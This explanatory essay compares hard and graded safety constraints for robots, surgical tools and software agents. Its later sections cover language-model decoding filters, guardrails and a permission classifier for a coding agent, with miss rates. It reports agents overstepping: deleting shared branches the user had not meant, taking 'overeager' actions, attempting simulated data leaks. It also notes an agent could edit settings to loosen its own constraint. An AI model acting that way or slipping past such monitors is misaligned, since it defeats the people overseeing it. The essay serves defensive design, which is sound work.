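When the possible harm is severe, the rule of yielding more under uncertainty may be backwards. In the margin calculation, doubling the map error to 10 mm raises the escape rate of a hard boundary with a 10 mm margin from 2.3% to 15.9%. If the boundary also yields 5 mm because uncertainty is high, the rate reaches 31%. To get back to 2.3% with a hard boundary, the designer would have to double the margin to 20 mm.

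Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an escape costs. Suppose each millimeter of safe ground that the layer refuses costs one unit, and each escape costs H units. Let z be the margin divided by the map error σ. The total cost is lowest where

φ(z)/Φ(z) = σ/H

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under that curve to the left of z. The table gives the best position for the point where the agent finally has to stop.

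| Cost of an escape | Map error 5 mm | Map error 10 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 mm inside the estimated edge | 3.0 mm beyond it |
| 100 | 10.2 mm inside | 16.9 mm inside |
| 1,000 | 14.8 mm inside | 27.2 mm inside |

If the possible harm is mild, the layer should loosen as its uncertainty grows, because it would otherwise block many safe actions to prevent something that matters little. If the harm is severe, the layer should become stricter as uncertainty grows. A simulated robot that falls only needs a reset, so allowing more slack under uncertainty may well suit Ju and colleagues' task, but the same rule would be a poor choice for a robot arm working next to a person's face.

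The system of Eisele and colleagues, described earlier, strictly keeps the robot out of states where its model is uncertain. A designer who needs slack only to avoid enormous corrections could instead allow it in those states but cap the total, and have the robot stop or hand over to a backup controller when the total reaches the cap.

### A soft band in front of a hard limit

A cap on slack creates two boundaries. The outer one is hard, and in the band between them the layer resists the agent but can give way. This band takes up part of the margin. With a map error of 5 mm, a designer could start the band 15 mm inside the estimated edge and put the hard limit 10 mm inside that edge. The agent can then use up 5 mm of the margin by pushing, and the remaining 10 mm covers errors in the map.

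The agent escapes at most 2.3% of the time, whatever it does. If it always pushes, the band gains nothing over a hard boundary at 10 mm. With the selective agent from before, the escape rate falls to about 0.35%, and the layer blocks 10.6 mm of safe ground on average, only slightly more than the hard boundary's 10.0 mm. The design therefore works better when the agent's pushes are informative, and limits the damage when they are not. A real agent may be worse at telling safe from unsafe ground near the edge, which would make the gain smaller.

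The soft layer also has to be stiff enough to stop the robot within the band. With a squared penalty of weight λ and a barrier function, a robot with a constant proposed speed v toward the boundary comes to rest v/(αλ) past the soft boundary. Suppose the software caps proposals at 0.5 m/s, α is 2 per second, and the designer can allow the robot to go 0.05 m past the soft boundary. Then λ has to be at least 0.5/(2 × 0.05) = 5.

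At λ = 5, a robot under the strongest permitted push moves through the band at a speed, per second, of 1.67 times its remaining distance to the hard limit. If the hard limit is a barrier function with the same α of 2, it allows speeds up to twice the remaining distance per second, so it never has to intervene while the soft layer works as designed. If it does intervene, an engineer knows that something has gone wrong, such as an obstacle moving or a motor not following its command.

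With λ = 2, the same push would carry the robot 12.5 cm past the soft boundary, but the hard limit would stop it at 5 cm. A persistent agent would spend much of its time at that limit, so the band would do little more than delay the agent.

The soft band's width can vary from place to place. Most of the margin around a cardboard box can be soft, but around a person the designer may want no soft band, and a wider margin where the cameras have a poor view. Both choices require the layer to recognize what it is protecting, so if it misidentifies the object, it also applies the wrong stiffness.

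### Firm boundaries in bone surgery

Surgeons already rely on firm boundaries to replace joints. Stryker's Mako robot holds a bone saw that the surgeon moves by hand, and its software keeps the saw inside a region planned from a CT scan. A Stryker executive says in Today's Medical Developments that there have been more than 2 million Mako operations, in 46 countries.

*Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Dretakis and Koutserimpas, 2024) describes a cutting window that the surgeon "cannot" break: it "cannot be violated". *Individualized alignment in total knee arthroplasty using image-based robotic assistance* explains that when the surgeon is about to leave the zone, the robot counteracts the movement or stops the blade. The 2015 clearance documents, republished by Innolitics, state that the robot passed a test of how accurately it keeps to the perimeter,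 but they give no force or distance. So the boundary is firm, but these descriptions do not show how far past it a determined surgeon could push the arm.

Stopping the blade makes that question less important. A stopped saw 2 mm outside the zone does much less harm than one that is still cutting. The designer can therefore let the arm yield slightly under the surgeon's hand and still apply a hard limit to the cutting. A safety layer for a learned agent could similarly cut power to a tool when the arm leaves the permitted set, though this wouldn't help if the arm's movement is the danger.

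Some robots use only the second method. Souipas, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools*, give the example of the NAVIO, a handheld tool that slows or stops its cutting burr at the boundary. *Current concepts in robotic total hip arthroplasty* notes that this type of system does not constrain the surgeon's hand. This is partly because motors strong enough to do so would make a small tool hard to handle. Drilling into a human thigh bone can take almost 200 N, and a surgeon has to be able to tell the robot's resistance from the bone's. Souipas and colleagues add that designers can tune the resistance on some robots so that a surgeon can knowingly push through it.

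The Mako's boundary still allows some harmful cuts and blocks some good ones. Its map contains bone but no soft tissue, so a saw can cut the patellar tendon or a ligament without leaving the permitted region. Dretakis and Koutserimpas advise surgeons to watch the knee as well as the screen. Vibration from the saw can also move the knee, causing the robot to interrupt a cut that was going to plan. To prevent this, they recommend holding the leg still with a leg holder or the surgeon's free hand.

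A softer boundary would not protect the tendon and might make the cuts less accurate. Most of their advice is about keeping the map correct. The robot tracks each bone through markers on pins, so a loose pin shifts the boundary relative to the bone. They recommend rechecking reference points on the bone before sawing. If a pin comes loose before the first cut, the surgeon should fix it and repeat the registration, the step that matches the scan to the patient.

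Souipas and colleagues' experimental robot shows the difference between holding a boundary and putting it in the right place. In the task of staying inside a safe region, the robot resisted an operator who pushed outward, and the tool went 2.7 mm past the boundary on average. In the task of staying out of a restricted zone, the robot stopped every attempt to enter. But the camera system meant to place the boundaries located objects correctly only 54.7% of the time.

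The clinical evidence on rare harm is limited too. The study behind the Mako's clearance for total knee replacement followed 89 patients for three months, and none had any of the rare complications the study was designed to detect. With so few patients, the true complication rate could still be about 3%.

### Measuring a setting

To choose a stiffness for a particular agent and task, an engineer can measure both failures at several settings and plot one against the other. The measures are the share of safe actions that the layer changed and the share of episodes in which the agent left the safe set. For the test scenes, the safe set must be known from a source other than the layer, such as exact positions from a simulator. An agent that learned with the layer in place should train again at each setting.

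The points form a curve from strict settings, with many refusals and few escapes, to lenient ones. Changing the stiffness moves the system along this curve, while a better map or a more selective agent shifts the whole curve toward fewer failures of both kinds. A method that varies its stiffness is an improvement if it allows fewer escapes than a fixed setting with the same number of refusals.

Like stiffness, the look-ahead time can have this effect. In Ju and colleagues' tests, looking half a second ahead worked best under strong disturbances. Looking one second ahead tended to make the layer overcautious, which lowered the robot's reward and sometimes its success rate.

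To choose the best point on the curve, the engineer also has to weight each failure by how serious it is and how often the situation arises. Ju and colleagues compared their fall predictor with one based on an earlier system, SafeFall. The table shows the error rates.

| Ground | Error | Ju and colleagues | SafeFall type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Danger missed | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Flat | False alarm | 7.4% | 1.6% |
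| Uneven | Danger missed | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Uneven | False alarm | 6.1% | 1.3% |

Ju and colleagues prefer their own predictor because missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. How much worse it must be depends on how common danger is. If half of all situations are dangerous, their predictor is the better choice even when the two errors are equally bad. If only 1% are dangerous, false alarms have far more chances to occur, and their predictor is worth using only if a missed danger is at least 65 times as bad as a false alarm. The result is nearly the same on both kinds of ground. The absolute error rates should be treated with some caution, because the same table lists an accuracy of only about 60% for both predictors, much lower than those rates imply.

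Counting escapes also gives a scratch the same weight as a serious injury. If the engineer records how far the agent went past the edge and what it hit, the engineer can score each escape by its harm. Two settings with the same number of escapes can then have very different total scores.

The strict end of the curve matters most for severe harm, but escapes there are so rare that several settings may look equally safe in a test. Engineers can partly solve this problem by measuring the map's errors directly, since every mapped object provides a measurement whether or not the agent goes near it. They can then calculate the escape rate for any margin and any amount of yielding, as in the first example, but they should use the measured errors, including the largest ones. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 mm, a hard boundary with a 20 mm margin allows an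 escape about once in 30,000 attempts. If the cameras also miss one object in 1,000 entirely, the rate is about 30 times higher, and making the boundary stiffer does not lower it.

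## Graded constraints for agents that use software tools

An agent that works on a computer proposes commands, messages and payments instead of velocities. A safety layer can check these before they run, but it usually can't correct them by projection, which replaces an action with the nearest permitted one and so needs a measure of distance between actions. If a speed of 0.5 m/s is too fast, the layer can reduce it to the nearest permitted speed, perhaps 0.4 m/s, but there is no nearest permitted version of the command "delete these files". Deleting half of the files may still destroy the one that matters, and paying the wrong person $50 instead of $100 is still a mistake.

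Some software actions contain a number that a layer can limit. Suppose an agent has a budget of $1,000, and the layer caps each payment at 20% of what is left. The first payment can be at most $200 and the next $160, so the total stays below $1,000 however many payments the agent makes. This is a barrier function, with the remaining budget as h. But the cap would block a legitimate payment of $300, and it doesn't check whom the agent is paying.

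Most constraints on software agents concern the recipient, the content or the user's permission, which have no natural scale for measuring how close an action is to violating the constraint. Some researchers have therefore looked for other measures of distance, for example in the probabilities of a language model's next words or in the consequences of an action. Other designers don't measure distance and instead grade the constraint layer's response.

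### Filtering the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software then draws one at random. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, put a filter between these two operations. A second model scores the text, and the score h is positive when the text is acceptable, which in their experiment meant positive in tone. The filter allows a token only if

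h(text with the token) ≥ γ · h(text so far)

Any token that keeps the text acceptable is allowed at γ = 0, while only tokens that don't lower the score h are allowed at γ = 1. As with α in a robot's filter, γ sets how early the constraint acts, and h stays at or above zero at every setting.

The filter sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero and scales up the rest. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that the result is the permitted distribution closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the allowed tokens had a total probability of 70%, the divergence is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, and if they had only 1%, it is 4.6. This distance depends only on how likely the model was to choose an allowed token, not on how similar the consequences would be.

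The paper also mentions a softer version that leaves disallowed tokens a small total probability. The chance that a text contains a disallowed token then grows with its length. If the chance is 5% at each step, a text of 100 tokens will contain at least one 99.4% of the time.

In tests on 50 openings, each continued by up to 30 tokens, the filter at γ = 0 raised the average rating for positive tone from 0.24 to 0.37 and barely changed the rating for naturalness. At γ = 1, the tone rating reached 0.66, but naturalness fell from 0.375 to 0.324, and one text ended in a string of hashtags. The strictest filter also took about four times as long per token, because it rejected about 10,500 candidates per text instead of a few hundred.

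This kind of filter has to score unfinished sentences, so it may block a compliment that opens with a criticism. Miyaoka and Inoue reduce this problem by scoring several tokens at once. The problem is worse for commands, because the last few characters can determine whether a command deletes one folder or the whole drive.

An ordinary barrier function lets the text stay arbitrarily close to the threshold, so Singh, Singh and colleagues add a margin in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026). If the filter keeps a margin of 0.10 and its scoring model differs from the real classifier by at most 0.03, the text still has a margin of at least 0.07 under the real classifier. They prove this for an idealized model in which text develops continuously, and state that the guarantee does not cover deployed language models.

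*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the constraint to a model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes before producing each token. Because these are vectors, projection works again. A trained network separates the hidden states of harmful responses from those of harmless ones. When a state is on the harmful side, the layer makes the smallest change that moves it back at a rate set by α. The table shows the effect on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, including its resistance to prompts adapted to elicit harmful answers.

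| α | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 28% | 55.7% |
| 0.001 | 57% | 28% | 55.7% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 3% | 77% | 37.8% |

Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 more than halves the successes with almost no downside. After that, every improvement brings many more refusals. Even the mildest setting cut this model's score on math word problems from 25% to 13%, so a small change to a hidden state can apparently change an answer a lot. However, three larger models lost less than 2 points at α = 0.01.

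### Steering back instead of refusing

Refusing to act can be unsafe. If an agent is driving a car toward an obstacle, a filter that blocks its next command may cause a crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with one intended to get the system out of danger.

Some guardrails measure how far an agent is from a bad outcome. In a driving task, this margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and in a shopping task it is the number of dollars left under the budget. A small language model learns by trial and error to estimate the smallest future margin from text descriptions. Some robot filters also use this quantity, called the reachability value. If the estimate is negative, the guardrail replaces the agent's action with its own.

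In the shopping task, the cart started over a $50 budget, and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. A guardrail that only refused actions would have left the cart over budget. The trained guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, while the model it was built from succeeded from five. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven, without special training. With only eight carts, these results are weak evidence.

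In the driving tests, the car reached its goal safely in 77% of runs when the trained guardrail chose every action, compared with 85% for a guardrail that received the exact state of the simulation. Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail that stopped the run whenever it detected danger. Agents using it had the fewest crashes but reached the goal no more often than unprotected agents. Adding a recovery policy didn't help much because this guardrail detected danger too late.

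The trained guardrail sometimes overestimated its ability to recover. It recognized only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery attempt would fail. It also needs a fixed definition of failure and a simulator that shows which outcomes are harmful. No one has a simulator that shows which files on a shared drive colleagues will need next year.

### From trigger to enforcement

Rules are easier to write and inspect than learned guardrails. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, an agent has access to a bank account, and a user asks it to send $100 to Bob.

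1. The agent proposes the transfer. This triggers the rule before any money moves.
2. The software checks whether the recipient is a verified family member.
3. If Bob is the user's son, the transfer goes ahead.
4. If Bob is someone else, the software pauses and asks the user, who can approve the transfer or cancel it.

A rule can prompt the user, stop the agent, run a predefined action instead, or have a language model reconsider the step. The rule checks take milliseconds.

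In a test with simulated household robots, unprotected agents completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With the rules on, they completed none in any of the ten categories, while their success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the result shows that the software reliably enforces a rule once somebody has thought of it. When a language model wrote the rules instead, precision was 96% but recall was only 71%, so the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

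Many instructions can't be expressed as permission rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security instructions that developers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An automated classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in permission rules could enforce 16.6% of them, and labels from human annotators support an even lower figure. A permission rule can block a command, a file path or a web domain, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because whether a commit breaks that instruction depends on what is in the files.

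### Tidying a shared drive

A layer can do more than allow or refuse a proposed action. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a team's shared drive, and the agent proposes to delete 60 files that nobody has opened for two years.

| Response | What happens |
|---|---|
| Allow | The agent deletes the 60 files |
| Narrow the scope | It deletes only those the user created |
| Use a sandbox | It deletes them in a copy of the drive, where someone can inspect the result |
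| Delay | The files go to a holding folder for 30 days |
| Ask a person | The user sees the list and decides |
| Refuse | The files stay where they are |

The intermediate responses change what an action can reach, when it takes effect, or who must approve it, but none of them carries out only a fraction of the action.

Suppose 56 of the files are outdated copies and four are signed contracts the team still needs. A hard rule against deletion saves the contracts but also keeps all 56 copies. It doesn't stop the agent from moving files, which can break links that other people rely on.

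A soft rule might estimate the chance that someone still needs each file, and allow deletion when the estimate is below a threshold. At a threshold of 5%, it might remove 40 of the copies and one contract, and at 20%, 54 copies and three contracts. With a spring wall, a slight error leads to a slight penetration, but here the team loses a whole contract if its estimate is 4% and the threshold is 5%.

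A layered rule sets different limits for different parts of the job, much like a soft band in front of a hard limit. The agent can sort files freely, while the software logs every move so that it can be reversed. When the agent deletes a file, the file only moves to a holding folder. After 30 days, a person reviews a list of the files in the folder, with those most likely to matter at the top, and decides whether to empty it. The agent cannot permanently delete a file, whatever reason it gives.

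Under the layered rule, all 60 files leave the drive at once, and anyone who notices within a month that a contract is missing can get it back. The team could still lose a contract it needs once a year if the reviewer approves the list without reading it. The rule also frees no storage space for a month.

### A permission classifier in use

Claude Code originally asked its users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In "auto mode", a language model makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real case much like that of the shared drive. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code repository). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

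Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. It always allows the agent to read and search files. It also allows the agent to edit files inside the project, because developers can review and undo the edits with version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

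The classifier has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. The second reasons step by step about only the blocked actions and can allow them. Anthropic measured how often the classifier wrongly blocked or wrongly allowed actions, using 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

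| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release blocked actions, so it reduces over-blocking but increases misses. It withdraws about 95% of the unnecessary blocks and only about 11% of the correct ones.

If one action in 1,000 is overeager, the second stage prevents about 81 unnecessary blocks per 1,000 actions but lets through about 0.1 more overeager actions. At that rate, the second stage is worth using unless a missed overeager action is more than about 780 times as bad as an unnecessary block. A block does little harm because the agent receives the reason for it and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user to step in.

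The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately made the user's permission unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions and blocked 20% of the safe ones. These rates show where the layer is weak, though they don't describe ordinary use. Of the 115 unsafe actions it missed, 51 were file edits that never went to the classifier, so a stricter threshold would not have caught them.

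*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the same operation is permitted in some contexts and forbidden in others. In one part, language models reviewed 1,215 requests taken from public examples for access-control software. The best model wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests and wrongly denied ten of 767 permitted ones. The wrong approval let a user view a whole folder because the user owned a document inside it.

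Jing and colleagues then added a second reviewer and required both to agree. This removed the one wrong approval but rejected another 171 lawful requests. On this evidence, the second reviewer is worth having only if a wrong approval is more than 171 times as bad as a wrong denial.

Some of the apparent strictness came from formatting errors. In one run, a smaller model had to write a structured report on each request, and the software blocked any request whose report it couldn't read. The system carried out none of the 80 forbidden requests, but only 10 of the 80 lawful ones. When the researchers forced the report into a fixed format, the system carried out 71 of the lawful requests and still none of the forbidden ones.

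### Approval by habit

Asking a person for approval works only if the person considers the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents.

Clearer evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six of the commands the classifier missed, so their judgment added little to the classifier's.

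Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

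Frequent permission prompts also lead people to remove the constraint. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules to approve some shell commands automatically. A softer layer that people leave on may therefore prevent more harm than a strict one they disable. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

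Users can still choose another mode, but the agent shouldn't be able to choose for them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the software ignores auto mode if it is set in a project's own settings files. The agent can edit most project files without review, so it could otherwise loosen its own constraint.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Anthropic rated the harm in those sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, which is fully reversible, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A single threshold for all of these would be too strict for the least harmful actions or too lenient for the most harmful. A lenient threshold suits scratch files because restoring one takes a minute or two, a loss far smaller than 780 times that of an unnecessary block. The loss of a production database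 can easily be greater than that.

Auto mode makes a similar distinction. The classifier is supposed never to approve sending code or secrets outside, even when the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. The experiment with the testers suggests that these reviews should be rare and done with full attention. Since users reject plans far more often than single commands, it may help to show them all the irreversible steps together before the agent starts.

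Designers can also make more actions reversible. The software can hold an email for ten minutes or a payment for an hour, and it can take a snapshot of a database before the agent changes it. The layer can then let the agent proceed even when the classifier is unsure. This works only if someone notices the mistake in time and the agent can't delete the snapshot. Version control can restore an edited file, but it can't undo what another program did after reading it. No delay can recall a secret that has already left the company, so constraints on disclosure have to act before then.
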